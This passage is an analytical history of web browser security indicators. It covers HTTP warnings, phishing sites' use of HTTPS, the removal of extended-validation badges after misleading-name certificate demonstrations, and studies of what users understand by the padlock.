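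Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) announced in February that Chrome 68 would mark all HTTP pages as "not secure". At the time, HTTPS protected 68 per cent of Chrome traffic on Android and Windows. By the launch in July, the Android figure was 76 per cent, up from 42 per cent when Google announced its long-term plan nearly two years earlier. Over the same period, the number of the 100 most visited sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83.

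The label was less conspicuous than it may seem from the table. It was still grey in Chrome 68, according to VentureBeat's *Chrome will remove secure label on HTTPS sites in September* (2018). Phones had no room for the words, so Chrome showed only the circle, which the designers had modelled on an information symbol.

Firefox introduced its warnings at about the same time as Chrome, but in a different order. In January 2017 Mozilla announced that upcoming versions would display a message when a user clicked into a username or password field on an unencrypted page. Cloudflare considered this more prominent than Chrome's label, since it appeared where the user was about to type. Firefox 59, released in early 2018, included a "not secure" label for all HTTP pages, but users had to turn it on in the advanced settings. Firefox 70 showed a crossed-out padlock on every HTTP page by default. It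 was released in October 2019, fifteen months after Chrome 68.

### "Safe by default"

In May 2018 Google explained why it would also remove the reassuring label. Schechter (2018) wrote in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* that users "should expect that the web is safe by default" and that Chrome would warn them when there was a problem. The padlock was also supposed to go. Cloudflare had predicted it would disappear in January 2019, but Chrome kept it until 2023.

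VentureBeat's reporter called the plan to remove the green "Secure" label an odd decision, preferring to see it before logging in or entering a card number. Checking for the label protected the reporter against one danger, unencrypted forms, but Chrome 68 already marked those "Not secure". The removal therefore affected only people who had learned to look for "Secure" and didn't know about the new label, since they now had to learn to look for "Not secure" instead.

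*Chrome drops secure label for HTTPS websites* (2018), by the security company Sophos, raised the more serious objection that phishing sites could also use HTTPS, and that legitimate sites using it could still fail to protect their users' data. Sophos wanted companies such as Google to find ways to filter out bad sites instead of designing more icons.

The objection to Google's wording is fair. Under Chrome's secure default, an unmarked page has an encrypted connection to the domain in the address bar. "Safe" implies much more than that, as "Secure" did. Removing the green label still has one clear advantage, which is that Chrome no longer puts a reassuring word beside a fraudster's page. Users may still assume that a page without a warning is honest, and Jackson and colleagues saw signs of this in 2006 among people who had read about the phishing filter.

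### Phishing sites get padlocks too

Fraudsters also adopted HTTPS. The security firm PhishLabs found it on about 25 per cent of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017, 35 per cent in the second quarter of 2018 and 49 per cent in the next quarter. By early 2021 the firm found it on 82.7 per cent.

Some of this increase required no effort from fraudsters. A fraudster who breaks into a legitimate website and hides a fake login page there also gets the use of the site's certificate, so as more sites adopted HTTPS, more hijacked sites had it. Fraudsters who registered their own domains could get the same free, automated certificates as any small business. From January 2017 they also had the same incentive as those businesses to use HTTPS, because Chrome would label a fake login page without it "Not secure".

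How strongly a padlock suggests that a site is honest depends on how much more common padlocks are among honest sites than among phishing sites, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. If 30 per cent of honest sites and 5 per cent of phishing sites have a padlock, seeing one favours honesty by six to one. If the shares are 95 and 83 per cent, the ratio is only about 1.1 to one.

| | Padlock rare | Padlock common |
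|---|---|---|
| Honest sites with a padlock | 30% | 95% |
| Phishing sites with a padlock | 5% | 83% |
| How strongly a padlock favours honesty | 6 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| How strongly its absence favours phishing | 1.4 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

Only the 83 per cent measures what it describes, and it is rounded from PhishLabs' figure for early 2021. The 5 per cent is invented. The 30 and 95 per cent are also illustrative. They are close to the HTTPS share of page loads in 2014 and around 2020, but they are not based on a count of honest sites.

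If a user thinks a site is equally likely to be honest or fraudulent, a padlock raises the chance that it is honest from 50 to 86 per cent in the first situation, but only to 53 per cent in the second. Looking for the padlock may once have been a reasonable rule of thumb against phishing, but it stopped being one as HTTPS spread.

A missing padlock became a stronger sign of fraud. In the first situation, 95 per cent of phishing sites and 70 per cent of honest sites lack one, a ratio of about 1.4. In the second, the shares are 17 and 5 per cent, a ratio of 3.4. For the same user, the chance of fraud given a missing padlock rises from 58 to 77 per cent. Marking insecure pages therefore makes more sense on the later web, where it raises far fewer false alarms. But it also catches fewer phishing sites, since 83 out of 100 have a padlock, so "Not secure" is useful mainly as a warning about the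 network.

### Did the padlock make phishing more effective?

A security indicator that has lost its value can still do harm if people keep trusting it. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues tested this outside the laboratory in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy* (2019). On 28 March 2018 they sent 266 staff of a university's IT organisation a fake security alert warning that their device might have been compromised. The email linked to a copy of the university's login page at illinois-abuse.com, a domain the university did not own. Half of the staff, chosen at random, received an HTTP link and the other half an HTTPS link. The researchers also varied whether the email itself travelled over an encrypted connection, which made almost no difference.

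Among people who opened the email, 72 per cent of those sent the HTTPS link followed it (47 of 65), compared with 60 per cent of those sent the HTTP link (45 of 75). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Of those who reached the page, 68 per cent entered a username and password on the HTTPS version and 56 per cent on the HTTP version, which is not a significant difference either (p = 0.31). The abstract gives the HTTPS figure as 58 per cent, but the counts in the paper, 32 of 47, come to 68 per cent. Ma and colleagues called their results "merely suggestive", and later papers overstate them when they cite the experiment as proof that HTTPS makes phishing more effective.

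The results also call for caution because the researchers counted an email as opened when the recipient's software downloaded an embedded logo, and some email programs block such images. They detected openings by 52 per cent of the HTTPS group and 62 per cent of the HTTP group. If everyone who was sent an email is counted, the difference in visits almost disappears, with 45 of 122 people (37 per cent) following the HTTP link and 47 of 125 (38 per cent) following the HTTPS link. On the same basis, 20 per cent entered a password on the HTTP page and 26 per cent on the HTTPS page, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

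Even with more participants, the experiment could not have isolated the padlock's effect, because in March 2018 Chrome marked an unencrypted login page "Not secure" and an encrypted one "Secure". Any difference in passwords entered could reflect the warning as well as the reassurance. The participants were also mostly technology professionals. The padlock may plausibly have helped phishers, given how many people misread it, but this study does not settle whether it did.

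### Warnings that interrupt

"Not secure" meant that users no longer had to spot a missing security indicator, but it was still a small label they had to notice beside the address. Browsers also had active warnings for faulty certificates, such as the full-page warning where nearly half of the bank customers stopped in the 2007 experiment.

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, tested these pages more directly. They surveyed more than 400 internet users, then showed 100 people one of five certificate warnings, assigned at random, as they tried to complete tasks online. At a bank's site, 90 per cent of those who saw the Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 warning carried on to the site. With Firefox 3, which made users click through several steps to continue, 55 per cent did. Two warnings designed by the researchers did about as well, at 45 and 60 per cent.

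An active warning can hold people's attention and still fail to stop them. Many have good reason to continue, because most certificate warnings appear when a site owner has let a certificate expire or set it up wrongly. A user who clicks through ten of these without harm learns that the warning means little. Sunshine and colleagues concluded that browsers should show fewer warnings, by blocking clearly unsafe connections and allowing harmless ones without a warning.

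Data from real browsing were more encouraging. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings displayed by Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings in either browser. They clicked past 33 per cent of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome. This difference is large enough to show that people do not ignore all warnings and that design matters. Firefox required more clicks to bypass a warning, but it also remembered a user's exceptions permanently by default, so its users probably saw the same warning less often.

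Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the new design, which made the safe choice a bright button and moved the option to continue out of immediate view. Nearly 30 per cent more users turned back. The researchers had also hoped to help people understand the danger better, but reported that they had failed.

Even a good warning loses some of its effect when people see it repeatedly, which is called habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured habituation with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less over time. The decline was slower when the warning's appearance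 kept changing, but showing a warning rarely avoids much of the problem.

By October 2026 unencrypted pages were rare enough for Google to actively warn users about them. Chrome now asks every user for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, unless they turn the setting off. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of the "Not secure" label that led to the change. Users can overlook the label, and it never appears when an insecure page immediately redirects the browser. It also appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

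Google designed the prompt to appear rarely. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that after a user approves a site, Chrome does not ask about it again unless they stay away for at least two weeks. Chrome also skips private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, which cannot get a publicly trusted certificate and can be attacked only by someone on the same local network. Thompson and colleagues had tried the setting on a small share of users the year before and found that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In the early stages of the full launch, nearly 95 per cent of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week, and fewer than 1 per cent saw three or more.

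People are less likely to become habituated to a prompt that appears this rarely, but these numbers don't measure how many people turn back when they see it. A phishing site with a valid certificate does not trigger the prompt.

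## Chrome and Firefox remove the extended-validation badge, 2017 to 2019

### Two genuine badges with misleading names

The laboratory studies of 2006 to 2008 gave little sign that people used the EV badge to spot fakes. In 2017 two researchers showed that a fraudster could also fairly easily get an EV certificate in a name that would fool people. Until then, supporters of EV could still argue that the badge was accurate because fraudsters could not get such certificates.

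James Burton, in *First part of phishing with EV*, described setting up a British company called "Identity Verified", a name he chose because it would look like a statement that a phishing site was safe. An agent registered the company by the next day for less than £40 and, as far as Burton knew, did not check his identity. A certificate authority would need to find the company's telephone number in an independent database, so he used a form to add his mobile number to the business directory Dun and Bradstreet. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, issued a free trial EV certificate after a day "and a bit of pushing". Its competitor Comodo refused, citing compliance issues.

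Burton put copies of the Google and PayPal sites on the domain nothing.org.uk, without collecting any data, and looked at them in several browsers. Chrome showed the company name, "Identity Verified", next to the domain, so a careful user could still see that the page did not belong to PayPal. Apple's Safari showed the company name in place of the domain, so its users saw "Identity Verified" at the top of the fake PayPal page and no address.

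In December 2017 Ian Carroll published a second demonstration. The payments company Stripe, Inc is registered in Delaware, and Carroll registered another Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes him putting the cost at $100 for the company and $77 for an EV certificate from Comodo. The process took him less than an hour of work, and he had the certificate about 48 hours after registering the company. Safari made this attack easier too. *12th December 2017* (Willison, 2017) quotes Carroll's explanation that an attacker would not even need a convincing domain, because Safari would show the company's name in place of the domain.

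### Why the rules allowed both

Both companies existed, and both certificates named them correctly. The CA/Browser Forum's rules of July 2016 required an EV certificate to contain the company's full legal name as officially recorded where it was registered. They did not require the name to be unique anywhere else. Each US state keeps its own register, so a company that registers a name in Delaware gains no right to it in Kentucky. In the sequel *Final part of phishing with EV*, Burton pointed out that companies can have good reasons to share a name. A firm that paints stripes on pavements might also call itself Stripe, Inc, and it should be able to get a certificate.

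Other fields in the certificate distinguished the two companies, but the badge showed only the name and a two-letter country code, which was "US" for both. To tell them apart, a customer would have had to open the certificate's details, find the word "Kentucky" and know that the payments company was registered in Delaware.

The rules also stated that an EV certificate gave no assurance that its holder was honest or obeyed the law, or that it was "safe" to do business with them. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) still contain this exclusion. A company called "Identity Verified" could therefore meet every requirement and receive a badge that seemed to show it was honest, law-abiding and safe to deal with.

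Certificate authorities did not know what to do about these cases. Comodo revoked Carroll's certificate in March 2018. In April GoDaddy issued him a new one and, according to Burton, revoked it within hours. Comodo then apologised to Carroll and offered him a new certificate. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018), published under the company's later name, explained that an employee had revoked the original partly because Carroll had posted a picture of what looked like the real Stripe site beside an identical copy. Senior managers had since found no attempt to deceive anyone. Burton then tried Comodo again through a reseller and got a certificate for "Identity Verified" in a few hours. Comodo soon revoked it because users could easily misinterpret the name.

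The industry's baseline rules required authorities to revoke any certificate containing "misleading" information, and people on a Mozilla mailing list disagreed about whether a company's real name could be misleading. Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, accepted that GoDaddy had followed the rules when it issued the certificate, but argued that the name was misleading because anyone who recognised "Stripe" would think of the payments company. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla agreed that the authorities had been obliged to revoke. Eric Mill replied that the certificate correctly described Carroll's company, and asked why the payments company deserved the name more.

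If authorities certify every registered company, customers can't tell from the badge which Stripe they have reached. If authorities refuse the less famous one, they have to judge fame, and an honest small business can suddenly lose its certificate. DigiCert's *Certificate Lifecycle Management* (2018) described a compromise. When someone applied for an EV certificate in a name that another DigiCert customer already had, DigiCert held the application and contacted the existing customer. It admitted that the process was not well defined, because its first significant conflict had occurred only weeks earlier. This check would also miss names that other authorities had certified.

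### Safari shows the domain again

Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018, with iOS 12 and macOS 10.14. Safari then showed the domain at every site and coloured it green if the site had an EV certificate. Under the new design, a visitor to Burton's fake PayPal page would have seen the domain nothing.org.uk in green.

This change fixed the most dangerous feature of the old display, which was that it hid the one clue an attacker could not fully control. The new display showed the address in green, but few users could have guessed what the green meant. By August 2019 Microsoft's Edge browser had also stopped showing company names in the address bar, according to *Intent to Ship*, Mozilla's announcement of its own change (Hofmann, 2019).

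### Hiding the badge from 1 per cent of Chrome users

The two demonstrations showed what an attacker could put in a badge, but not whether anybody would read it. Existing experiments on that question were about ten years old, had a few dozen participants each and tested early designs. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reported a much larger test on people using their own browsers for their own purposes. All six authors worked for Google, and one of them, Emily Schechter, had announced Chrome's "Not secure" labels, so the team had an interest in the result. Their measurements were detailed enough for readers to judge it themselves.

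For this experiment, Chrome's developers hid the EV badge from a random 1 per cent of users of Chrome's stable release, the version most people have. These users saw an ordinary padlock at sites with EV certificates. Another 1 per cent kept the badge as a control group. Each group included millions of installations. The researchers compared the two groups' behaviour from 15 to 28 January 2019.

They reasoned that if people relied on the badge, some should be more hesitant without it, perhaps leaving the page sooner, avoiding forms or declining to use a saved payment card. The table shows the main results. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of differences that fits the data reasonably well.

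| Behaviour | Badge shown | Badge hidden | Interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page loads that were at EV sites | 6.18% | 6.18% | −0.03 to +0.03 |
| EV pages left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
| Forms submitted, as a share of EV page loads | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
| Saved card details filled in, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
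| Downloads started, as a share of EV page loads | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Page Info opened, as a share of EV page loads | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant, but the samples were large enough to make most of the intervals narrow. The low end of the interval for form submissions is a reduction of 0.30 percentage points, or about seven in every thousand. The interval for saved cards is wider, but its low end is a reduction of only about 2 per cent. Form submissions are a rough measure of trust, since a search box is often a form too. Paying with a saved card is much closer to the decision the badge was meant to inform, and people without the badge did so slightly more often.

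Page Info is the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon beside the address. People who saw the badge opened it about twelve times as often as people who didn't, but very few of them did anything once it was open. Users looked at the certificate's details on about 22 of every million EV page loads with the badge and 17 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thompson and colleagues suggested that people may have clicked the badge by accident because it was a large target, or may have noticed it and been curious without letting it affect their decisions. They could not distinguish between these explanations with the data they had.

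### The one site that differed

An average over all EV sites could hide an effect at a few of them, so the researchers also looked separately at the 20 most visited. For each site they compared page visits per user and two versions of a score that measures how actively people use a site, which made 60 comparisons in total. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone would produce about three "significant" differences in 60 tests. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and accepted only results with p below about 0.0008.

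Six sites each had one result that passed the usual threshold, and just one site, identified only as Origin 15, passed the stricter one. Users with the badge loaded its pages 18.57 times on average and users without the badge 14.31 times, a drop of 4.26 visits or about 23 per cent (p = 0.00005). Thompson and colleagues describe the effect as small because visits vary widely from person to person.

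The correction protects against false alarms but can also dismiss real effects, and one pattern in these results deserves more attention than it got. Five of the six sites differed in the number of visits, and people without the badge visited all five less. Among 20 comparisons of visits, chance would normally produce about one such difference, in either direction. Some people may have hesitated at certain sites. Alternatively, the group without the badge may have happened to browse less overall, which would lower these counts because, unlike those in the table, they were not adjusted for each person's total browsing. The adjusted figure for all EV sites together, 6.18 per cent in both groups, supports the second explanation but does not rule out an effect at Origin 15.

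### What the design could not show

The researchers removed the badge from real sites, where the address and everything else looked normal, rather than send people to fake sites, which they avoided for ethical and practical reasons. This imitates an attack in which the fraudster copies a bank's page perfectly and uses a domain that looks nearly identical to the real one. EV's supporters had justified the badge as protection against this kind of attack, where the address doesn't help users spot the fake.

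The experiment did not cover clumsier fakes, such as a copy of PayPal's login page with an obviously wrong address. A customer might overlook the address at first, vaguely sense that the green name is missing, then look up and see the problem. Thompson and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. They also could not see reactions that their measurements did not capture, such as a user typing a throwaway password. Because they averaged results over two weeks, they could learn little about a person's first visit without the badge, when any surprise should have been greatest.

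Given these gaps, the badge could still help in some attacks. But a customer who ignores the missing badge when she pays at a site she uses regularly seems unlikely to notice its absence on a fake one.

### PayPal in Mexico and Google at TinyURL

Three online surveys covered questions that the field experiment could not. The first was about companies with the same name in different countries. Thompson and colleagues showed 592 people in the United States a picture of PayPal's login page and 650 people in the United Kingdom a picture of HSBC's. Each person saw one of five badges. One had the correct country code, one had no code, and the others had the codes for Mexico, Russia and Brazil. Participants rated how comfortable they would feel logging in, gave their reasons, and clicked on the parts of the picture that had influenced them.

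The country code made no significant difference in the United States (p = 0.88) or the United Kingdom (p = 0.64). Between 79 and 93 per cent of people in every group felt very or somewhat comfortable. No more than 8 per cent in any group mentioned that the code looked odd, and some of those people were not worried. One had never noticed "MX" on a PayPal page before but thought it "seems legit". Carroll's attack was harder to spot, because both companies in it were American.

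Between 16 and 35 per cent of people who explained their answer mentioned the padlock or another sign of HTTPS as a reason to feel comfortable with the login page. At most 2 per cent mentioned the EV badge, although it was beside the padlock in every picture, so it went almost entirely unnoticed. People also cited the page's familiar appearance, its simplicity and even its white space.

A survey of 290 people in the United States and 305 in the United Kingdom compared Safari's old display, which showed a verified company name in place of the address, with its new one, which showed the domain in green. Participants' comfort did not differ significantly between the two. Among the Americans who explained their answer, 13 per cent of those who saw the company name complained that they could not see the address, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw the domain.

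Without the badge, users would have the address to go by, so the researchers also tested whether a browser could make it easier to read. The important part of an address is the registrable domain, the name that an organisation registers, such as google.com in accounts.google.com. In November 2018 the researchers recruited 1,180 Americans and showed them a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The registrable domain is at the end, so that address belongs to TinyURL, a link-shortening service. One group saw Chrome's normal address bar, and six others saw designs that used colour or layout to emphasise "tinyurl.com".

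When asked to identify the site, 85 per cent said Google and only 13 per cent correctly named TinyURL. None of the designs made people significantly less comfortable about logging in. One design that showed only the registrable domain drew more comments about the strange address and about safety, but comfort was still close to the control group's (p = 0.50). One participant felt very comfortable "Because the URL looks like a Google page should."

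Most people in the survey could not rely on the address in place of the badge, which weakens a common argument for removing it. Thompson and colleagues concluded that browsers should use active warnings when a site's identity looks suspicious, for example when its domain closely resembles a popular one. They based this recommendation on earlier studies of warnings, since none of their own experiments tested one.

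### Chrome 77 and Firefox 70

Google announced on 8 August 2019 that Chrome 77, due the following month, would move the company name from the address bar to Page Info. The main reason O'Brien (2019) gave in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* was that the badge did not lead people to make safer choices. They still entered passwords and card numbers when it was altered or missing. O'Brien also wrote that the badge took up valuable space, could display confusing company names in a prominent place, and conflicted with Chrome's plan to show secure connections neutrally.

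In the accompanying Chromium document, Chrome's team acknowledged that no single study proved that the badge was completely ineffective or that nobody could make it effective. The team relied on the research as a whole and its own design principles. This was a reasonable basis for the decision, but the decision depended partly on those principles. A team that wanted more positive indicators could have read the same studies as a reason to try a better badge.

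Within days, hanno, a contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker, asked Firefox to follow, writing in *Move EV cert UI out of URL Bar* that there was little evidence that users understood EV and that browsers were moving towards marking insecurity instead of security. Mozilla announced on 12 August that Firefox would follow. Hofmann cited serious doubts that users notice when a positive indicator is missing. He also cited Burton's and Carroll's demonstrations, and noted that in the 18 months since Carroll's, nobody had found a fix for the problem of duplicate names.

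In October 2019, Firefox 70 moved the company name to a panel behind the padlock and turned the green padlock grey. Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019) described the whole redesign as a step towards treating HTTPS as the default. But the release also added a reassuring icon, a permanent "protections" icon that users could click to learn how Firefox was limiting tracking on the page.

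Both companies said they were moving the badge, not removing it. Paul Wouters disagreed in the discussion that followed a copy of the announcement on Mozilla's security policy list (Thayer 2019, *Intent to Ship*). He wrote that Mozilla was "basically removing it", since only a few geeks would find the name in its new place. Google's data support him. During its experiment, only 0.45 per cent of the users without a badge opened Page Info at an EV site, and Page Info is the panel where Chrome would now put the company's name.

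### The certificate industry's case

Certificate authorities had a direct financial interest in the badge, since it was the most visible thing customers got for the higher price of an EV certificate. They objected to both the decision and its speed. In *Mozilla's Announced Decision to Remove the Extended Validation UI Indicator*, Sectigo complained that Mozilla had acted without warning and called the change harmful to internet security.

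The industry made a serious argument that fraud rarely involved EV certificates. Entrust, another authority, pointed to studies of how often criminals used each type of certificate. One, by Georgia Tech researchers with funding from Sectigo, found that sites with EV certificates were rarely malicious. Doug Beattie, who worked for the authority GlobalSign, wrote on Mozilla's list that phishing sites used EV far less often than DV, and that he knew of no real attack like Carroll's.

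Nobody in the discussion seriously disputed the low rate of abuse. Tom Ritter replied in Thayer's thread that he did not doubt it, but said that users do not notice the difference between the certificates. A low rate of abuse means that a person who sees the badge is probably at an honest site, but it does not show whether a phishing victim would notice that the badge was missing.

A missing badge was also usually weak evidence of fraud. In Google's control group, EV sites accounted for about 6 per cent of page loads, so the other 94 per cent showed no badge. Even if no phishing site ever had one, a missing badge would shift the odds towards fraud by only 100 to 94, which would raise an estimate of 50 per cent to about 52. A missing badge is far more informative to a customer who knows that her bank always has one, but the security writer Troy Hunt doubted that many people knew this. He found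 that one of Australia's four largest banks had no EV certificate and that Danske Bank in Denmark had stopped using them. A Danske customer who had learned to check for the badge would have had a false alarm.

The rate of abuse may be low because the checks keep criminals out, as the industry believed, or because criminals don't bother with EV when a free DV certificate works just as well. Eric Rescorla made the second argument in the same thread, adding that if users really trusted EV more, an attacker might find it worth paying for. Beattie doubted that a phisher would spend the time and money that Carroll had. Carroll answered that he had obtained the certificate during lunch while he was still in high school. His success makes it harder to credit the checks alone for the low rate of abuse, but they may still deter some criminals, since Comodo turned Burton down at his first attempt.

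Kirk Hall of Entrust defended EV on other grounds, arguing in *Obtaining an EV cert for phishing* (Hall, 2017) that the rules had worked in Burton's case because the public could trace the company's owner if he did something wrong. An owner who lied to the authorities would risk prosecution, while a DV certificate would leave no such trail. He added that in nearly ten years Entrust had vetted thousands of organisations and never found a fake one. A reply in the same discussion compared this to a joke from *The Simpsons*, in which Lisa offers a rock as protection against tigers and cites the absence of tigers as proof. The comparison is a little unfair because Entrust did carry out checks, but Entrust would not have known about any fakes its checks missed. Burton had also pointed out that a criminal could buy a stolen identity for a few pounds and rent an address for the company.

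Traceability is still a real advantage when the details are true, as is the low rate of abuse, and neither depends on the address bar. Entrust wrote that anti-phishing services used EV to help identify safe sites, and that the browsers' changes didn't alter the certificates' technical properties. After Chrome 77, a filter or an investigator could still read the same company name, registration number and address.

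## Chrome replaces the padlock, 2021 to 2023

Chrome kept the padlock in its address bar for four years after removing the company badge. Google had said in 2018 that the padlock would eventually go too, but this was a harder decision because some people did look for the padlock and might miss it, whereas almost nobody had used the badge.

### The FBI's warning

In June 2019 the FBI told people not to rely on the padlock. Its public notice, *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns*, acknowledged that security training had encouraged people to look for it, a habit criminals were now exploiting by sending people to phishing sites with valid certificates. The FBI also advised people to confirm suspicious emails by telephone and to check links for misspellings or a wrong ending, such as ".com" where a government site should have ".gov". Many people would struggle to check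 links this way, given how few had recognised TinyURL's address in Google's survey the year before.

The FBI used loose wording that partly repeated the misreading it was warning readers about. It described certificates as "third-party verification that a site is secure" and said the lock was supposed to mean that visitors could share data safely.

### A survey about ordering plants

In 2021, von Zezschwitz and colleagues at Google surveyed 1,880 people in the United States to find out what they thought the padlock meant and how they would react if Chrome removed it. Participants were between 18 and 64, had used Chrome in the past week, and received $0.85 each. The researchers asked them to imagine that they were visiting an online shop for the first time and wondering whether it was safe to order plants there.

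Each person saw a picture of the shop in Chrome on a phone or computer, depending on which they normally used. The researchers randomly assigned each person an address bar with the usual padlock, a "tune" icon (often used for settings) or no icon. Respondents rated how far they agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, that it seemed secure and that they would probably continue with the order, and explained their answers in their own words. They then showed where they would click to learn more, looked at a picture of the Page Info panel and rated the shop again.

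### What the 11 per cent figure means

At the end, everyone saw the padlock and could tick more than one possible meaning. The most common choice was "the website is secure", at 74 per cent, followed by "the connection to the website is secure", at 70 per cent. Fifty-one per cent thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

Only 11 per cent expected just a secure connection, which is the padlock's intended meaning. Another 59 per cent expected a secure connection and other protections. The remaining 30 per cent expected only other protections, such as a defence against phishing.

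Google simplified this in its announcements. In July 2021, Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark of the Chrome team wrote that only 11 per cent of participants could correctly identify the padlock's meaning. That is true by the strictest standard, but 70 per cent included the correct meaning among their answers.

The strict standard probably exaggerates the confusion. Some people may have ticked both "the website is secure" and "the connection to the website is secure" because they saw no difference between them, and Chrome had displayed the word "Secure" beside the padlock until 2018. "Safe to enter data" is also ambiguous, since the data may be safe from eavesdroppers but not from a fraudulent shop. Anyone who had learned the padlock's meaning from the FBI's notice would have ticked both that option and the secure connection, and would have been counted as mistaken. The 30 per cent who did not tick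 the secure connection are clearer evidence of confusion.

One minor figure in the paper must be wrong. The researchers report that 27 per cent of people who ticked "the website is secure" also ticked the option about the connection. But 74 per cent of the sample ticked the first option and 70 per cent ticked the second, so at least 44 per cent must have ticked both. That is at least 59 per cent of those who ticked the first.

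A British survey also found that few people understood the padlock. Fiona Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* reported that, of the 463 people who answered a question about it, 63 per cent said they knew or thought they knew what it meant, but only 7 per cent gave the correct meaning. Others thought it meant that the site was genuine, or that it contained no viruses or suspicious links. The percentage who "understand" the padlock depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and mark the answers, so the 11 per cent is best read as the result of one demanding test.

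### Fewer people would order without the padlock

The answers about the order were less favourable to Google. With the padlock, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that they would probably continue, compared with 53 per cent with the tune icon and 50 per cent with no icon. Both differences from the padlock were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

| Version shown | Would probably continue | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, among those who mentioned it | Would continue, among the rest |
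|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% | 63% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 23% | 21% | about 63% |
| No icon | 50% | 26% | 17% | 61% |

The researchers did not give the last figure for the tune icon, but it can be calculated from the others in its row. People who did not mention the padlock were about equally willing to order in all three versions. The difference came from those who did mention it, who saw the padlock as a strong reason to buy and its absence as a strong reason not to. One wrote, "This website isn't trustworthy because there isn't a lock symbol before the URL."

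The second column again shows how easily people overlook a missing sign. Of the people shown the padlock, 44 per cent mentioned it, but only about a quarter of those not shown it mentioned that it was missing, even though the researchers had just asked everyone to judge the shop's security. The researchers assigned the icons at random, so each group should have contained about the same share of people who pay attention to padlocks.

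A fall in willing customers from 74 to 53 per cent would be disastrous for an honest shop. But respondents could not tell whether the shop was honest, and the padlock would presumably have helped a fraudulent shop with the same page just as much. The result therefore shows that removing the padlock could unsettle people at legitimate sites, and it is also the best evidence that the padlock led people to trust fraudulent sites more than they should have.

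Misunderstanding the padlock appeared to increase trust in the shop. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88 per cent of those who misunderstood it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent of those who understood it. The group that understood it was probably small, because few people met the researchers' standard for understanding.

### Why real shoppers might react less

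Von Zezschwitz and colleagues doubted that these effects would be as large in real browsing. They had asked people to think about trust, but someone shopping online may never make a conscious decision about it. Real customers also have a reason to carry on despite a missing icon because they want what they are buying, while respondents lost nothing by turning down an imaginary order of plants.

People answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted only "agree" and "strongly agree" as willingness to continue. They grouped people who chose the middle of the scale with those who would have refused, so the 47 per cent who did not agree in the tune version were not all ready to abandon their order.

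People have often behaved differently from how they say they would. In the 2007 bank experiment, all 27 customers using their own accounts logged in without the padlock. The comparison is imperfect, because they were visiting a bank they knew and nobody had asked them to assess it. But the result makes a fall of 21 percentage points in real purchases hard to believe.

The effect should also fade with time. In 2021 a missing padlock in Chrome normally meant that a site had no encryption, so the respondents who distrusted the shop were being reasonable. Once every encrypted site has the tune icon, a missing padlock no longer distinguishes one shop from another, and customers who have bought safely from several shops without a padlock have little reason to worry about the next. The survey could measure only people's first encounter with the change, before they had time to learn this.

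### Reassurance in the Page Info panel

Google wanted the new icon to lead more people to Page Info, which contains a site's settings and connection details. In the survey, it did not do so overall. When asked where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, 50 per cent of respondents clicked the padlock when shown it, and 40 per cent clicked the tune icon when shown that instead. When there was no icon, 16 per cent clicked the empty space in its place.

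Among people who had not mentioned the padlock earlier, 32 per cent clicked the tune icon, compared with 26 per cent who clicked the padlock in the first version. The researchers took this as a sign that the tune icon looked slightly more clickable to people unfamiliar with the padlock's function. But the two groups are not really comparable. The tune group must have included people who would have mentioned a padlock if they had seen one, and such people were more likely to click in that part of the screen anyway.

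The researchers then showed everyone a picture of Page Info with the message that the connection was secure, and asked about the order again. Willingness to continue rose in every version. Among those who had mentioned the padlock or its absence, it rose from 89 to 94 per cent in the padlock version, from 21 to 78 per cent in the tune version, and from 17 to 78 per cent in the version with no icon.

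Respondents had learned nothing new about the shop's honesty, since the message would be equally true of a phishing site with a valid certificate. It still won over most of the people whom the missing padlock had put off. Many also chose the panel's certificate entry as helpful, 30 per cent of them on desktop computers, though their comments suggest they knew only that certificates had something to do with security.

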